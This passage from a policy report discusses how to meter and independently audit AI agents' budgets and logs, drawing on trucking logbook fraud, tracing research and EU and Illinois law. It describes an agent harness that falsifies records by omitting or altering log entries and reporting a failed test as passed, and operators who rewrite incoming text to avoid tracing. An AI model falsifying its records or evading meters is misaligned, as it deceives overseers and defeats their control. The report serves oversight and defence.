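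Careful reading does not help much either. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, identified 37 percent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the originals. The AI model with the fewest false alarms identified 49 percent of the altered records. Officers also had difficulty spotting well-made false truck logs.

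Keeping a second record outside the harness worked. The researchers logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. They then checked each record against the other. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside record, and had invented or altered anything that appeared only in its own.

This exposed all 28 false records. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, where it flagged only real omissions by SWE-agent.

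The outside record has to cover actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the harness reported a failed software test to the model as passed. The log of messages contained the same false result, but the log of programs showed the failure in all 11 runs where this happened. A model provider sees only the messages, so it would have missed the failure.

These runs lasted at most seven minutes. The method assumes that the harness can't reach the model by another route and that the operator won't rewrite the outside record. The researchers checked that record against the provider's copies of 708 requests, and all of them matched.

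*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of the same problem, in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Without a record of who sent it, an auditor can't tell whether the agent broke the rule.

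### One owner, many agents

A budget shared by all of an owner's agents raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because measuring its use requires identifying which agents and accounts belong to that owner.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an identifier for each running copy of an agent, and suggests that identifiers could link sub-agents to the agent that started them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give every copy a new identifier, even a copy that runs for only a few seconds.

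That would help an investigator find which copy did something, but it would be a poor basis for a budget, since an owner could increase the budget by starting more copies. A version number wouldn't work either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents from the same release can share one. Strangers who use the same product would then share a budget.

It would be sensible to identify each copy of an agent for tracing and count its use against the owner's budget, though this is an inference. Mohammadi's shared budget also assumes that the system knows whom each agent works for, and it can't guarantee a limit on real losses if that information is wrong. Truck logs identify drivers by their government-issued driving licences, but carriers still managed to create duplicate accounts. Agents' owners have no comparable identifier in general use across model providers.

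Chocron and colleagues developed a way to trace an agent to an account after the fact. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, places a distinctive phrase or a made-up reference number where the agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its model, and the model's provider searches its logs from a narrow period for that text. A match identifies the session and the account.

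In tests on working agents, the method almost always worked when the operator wasn't trying to avoid detection. To handle operators who rewrite incoming text, the researchers used details the agent needed for its task, and these also worked well.

The researchers cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to show why such a method is needed. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own tests, but nothing in the attack traffic identified OpenAI as the source. The method doesn't cover models that operators run on their own computers, and it finds only one account even if the owner holds several. It would therefore help investigate a budget breach but couldn't keep a running total of what an agent has used.

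### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement doesn't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that recent amendments moved the date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Zhao gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products.

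Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does, so these rules won't cover many agents. Article 12 also requires records of events, not a running total or a budget. Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. In late September 2026, the European and international standards for AI logging were still awaiting final approval.

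The Act requires little independent testing of these logs. As adopted in 2024, it lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, much as makers of electronic logging devices do in the United States. Outside bodies must assess some biometric systems and many products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. Those assessments cover the logging duty. Regulators may demand a high-risk system's source code only when other tests and audits have proved insufficient.

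Illinois has gone further than any other US state in requiring outside audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require such audits.

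Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the law's audits compliance audits, and the duties in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) concern safety plans, risk assessments and incident reports. An auditor might examine a usage meter if a developer's safety plan relied on one. The law does not cover a company that only runs agents on another developer's model.

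Neither law therefore sets a general requirement for independent tests of the meter on an agent's budget.

### Lessons from trucking

The lessons here are inferences from the trucking record, not findings about AI agents.

Someone independent should test the meter. FMCSA let makers certify their own devices and has removed many of those devices over the past two years. Zhao outlines a test that would suit an agent's records, though nobody has run it. The tester would create known violations, delete some of the records, sign the shortened log again and see whether an auditor reached the right conclusion. For a budget, the tester could have an agent spend a known amount by several routes and compare that amount with the meter's count. The test would need to be repeated after software updates, since a new tool could give the agent a way to spend that the meter doesn't cover.

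The people who profit from an agent doing more work should not be able to edit the count of what it has used. Truck logs kept the original entry when a driver corrected it, but this did not help when the logging provider's staff could erase hours. An operator who finds a mistake, such as a payment counted twice, could add a correction with a reason, and somebody with no stake in the agent's output could decide whether to restore the budget.

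Inspectors used fuel and toll receipts to expose many false truck logs, and agents leave similar evidence. Bank statements list payments, mail gateways log emails, and providers' bills show tokens. Mohammadi proposes checking charges against settlement receipts, which show how much money came back. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every important kind of action and routinely comparing the two records. Routine comparison is better than waiting for an incident because it also finds honest gaps like SWE-agent's.

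Limits may also shift harm to actions the meter doesn't count, as the rise in unsafe driving after the mandate suggests. A cap on emails could lead to fewer emails with more recipients, or to posts on public websites. The operator could start recording such actions before the cap takes effect, without limiting them, and then watch for a rise. Counting recipients instead of emails would also close the most obvious gap.

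### Privacy, cost and central control

A complete record of an agent's work may contain medical details, trade secrets and private messages, and a second record creates another copy to protect. Several designs reduce this risk. *Mandato* (2026) proposes storing hashes instead of sensitive values. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can erase the contents of old entries without invalidating the hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry separately, so an operator can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

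These protections have limits. Someone could recover an email address from a plain hash by hashing likely addresses until one matched, unless the system added a secret random value before hashing. Bindschaedler and colleagues' entries also leave the time and the tool's name readable, and anyone who forced the operator to hand over a batch's key could read the whole batch.

Keeping a complete record also conflicts with privacy. An outside party can hold checkpoints without seeing any of the agent's work, but checkpoints reveal only later changes to the log. Somebody has to observe the agent's actions to catch one that was never logged. A reasonable compromise is to keep independent records only of actions that could do serious harm, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and to include only the details needed to check the count.

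The computing cost looks modest, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' $2.30 suggests. Dai and colleagues found that the outside record had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, though theirs was 2.78 times the size. Mohammadi's ledger reserved and confirmed a charge in less than three millionths of a second, but that test ran in one computer's memory and didn't include saving the result. People will probably cost more than computers, because somebody has to investigate each mismatch and pay for the independent tests. As with truck logs, those costs would weigh most on small operators.

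A harder objection is that a single body that issued every identifier and held every budget could shut down a competitor's or critic's agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that identifiers could help attackers target particular agents and their users. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favours unique identifiers that anyone can generate without a central provider. But one owner could generate a thousand of them, so they can't be used to enforce a shared budget unless something else links them to the owner.

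An owner that sets budgets for its own agents doesn't need a central body to measure their use, because it knows which agents it runs and an auditor can check the count. A central register becomes hard to avoid only if the law limits an owner's total use across several providers. Providers could then report totals to a regulator without disclosing the contents of the work, though the regulator would still learn who uses AI agents and how much.
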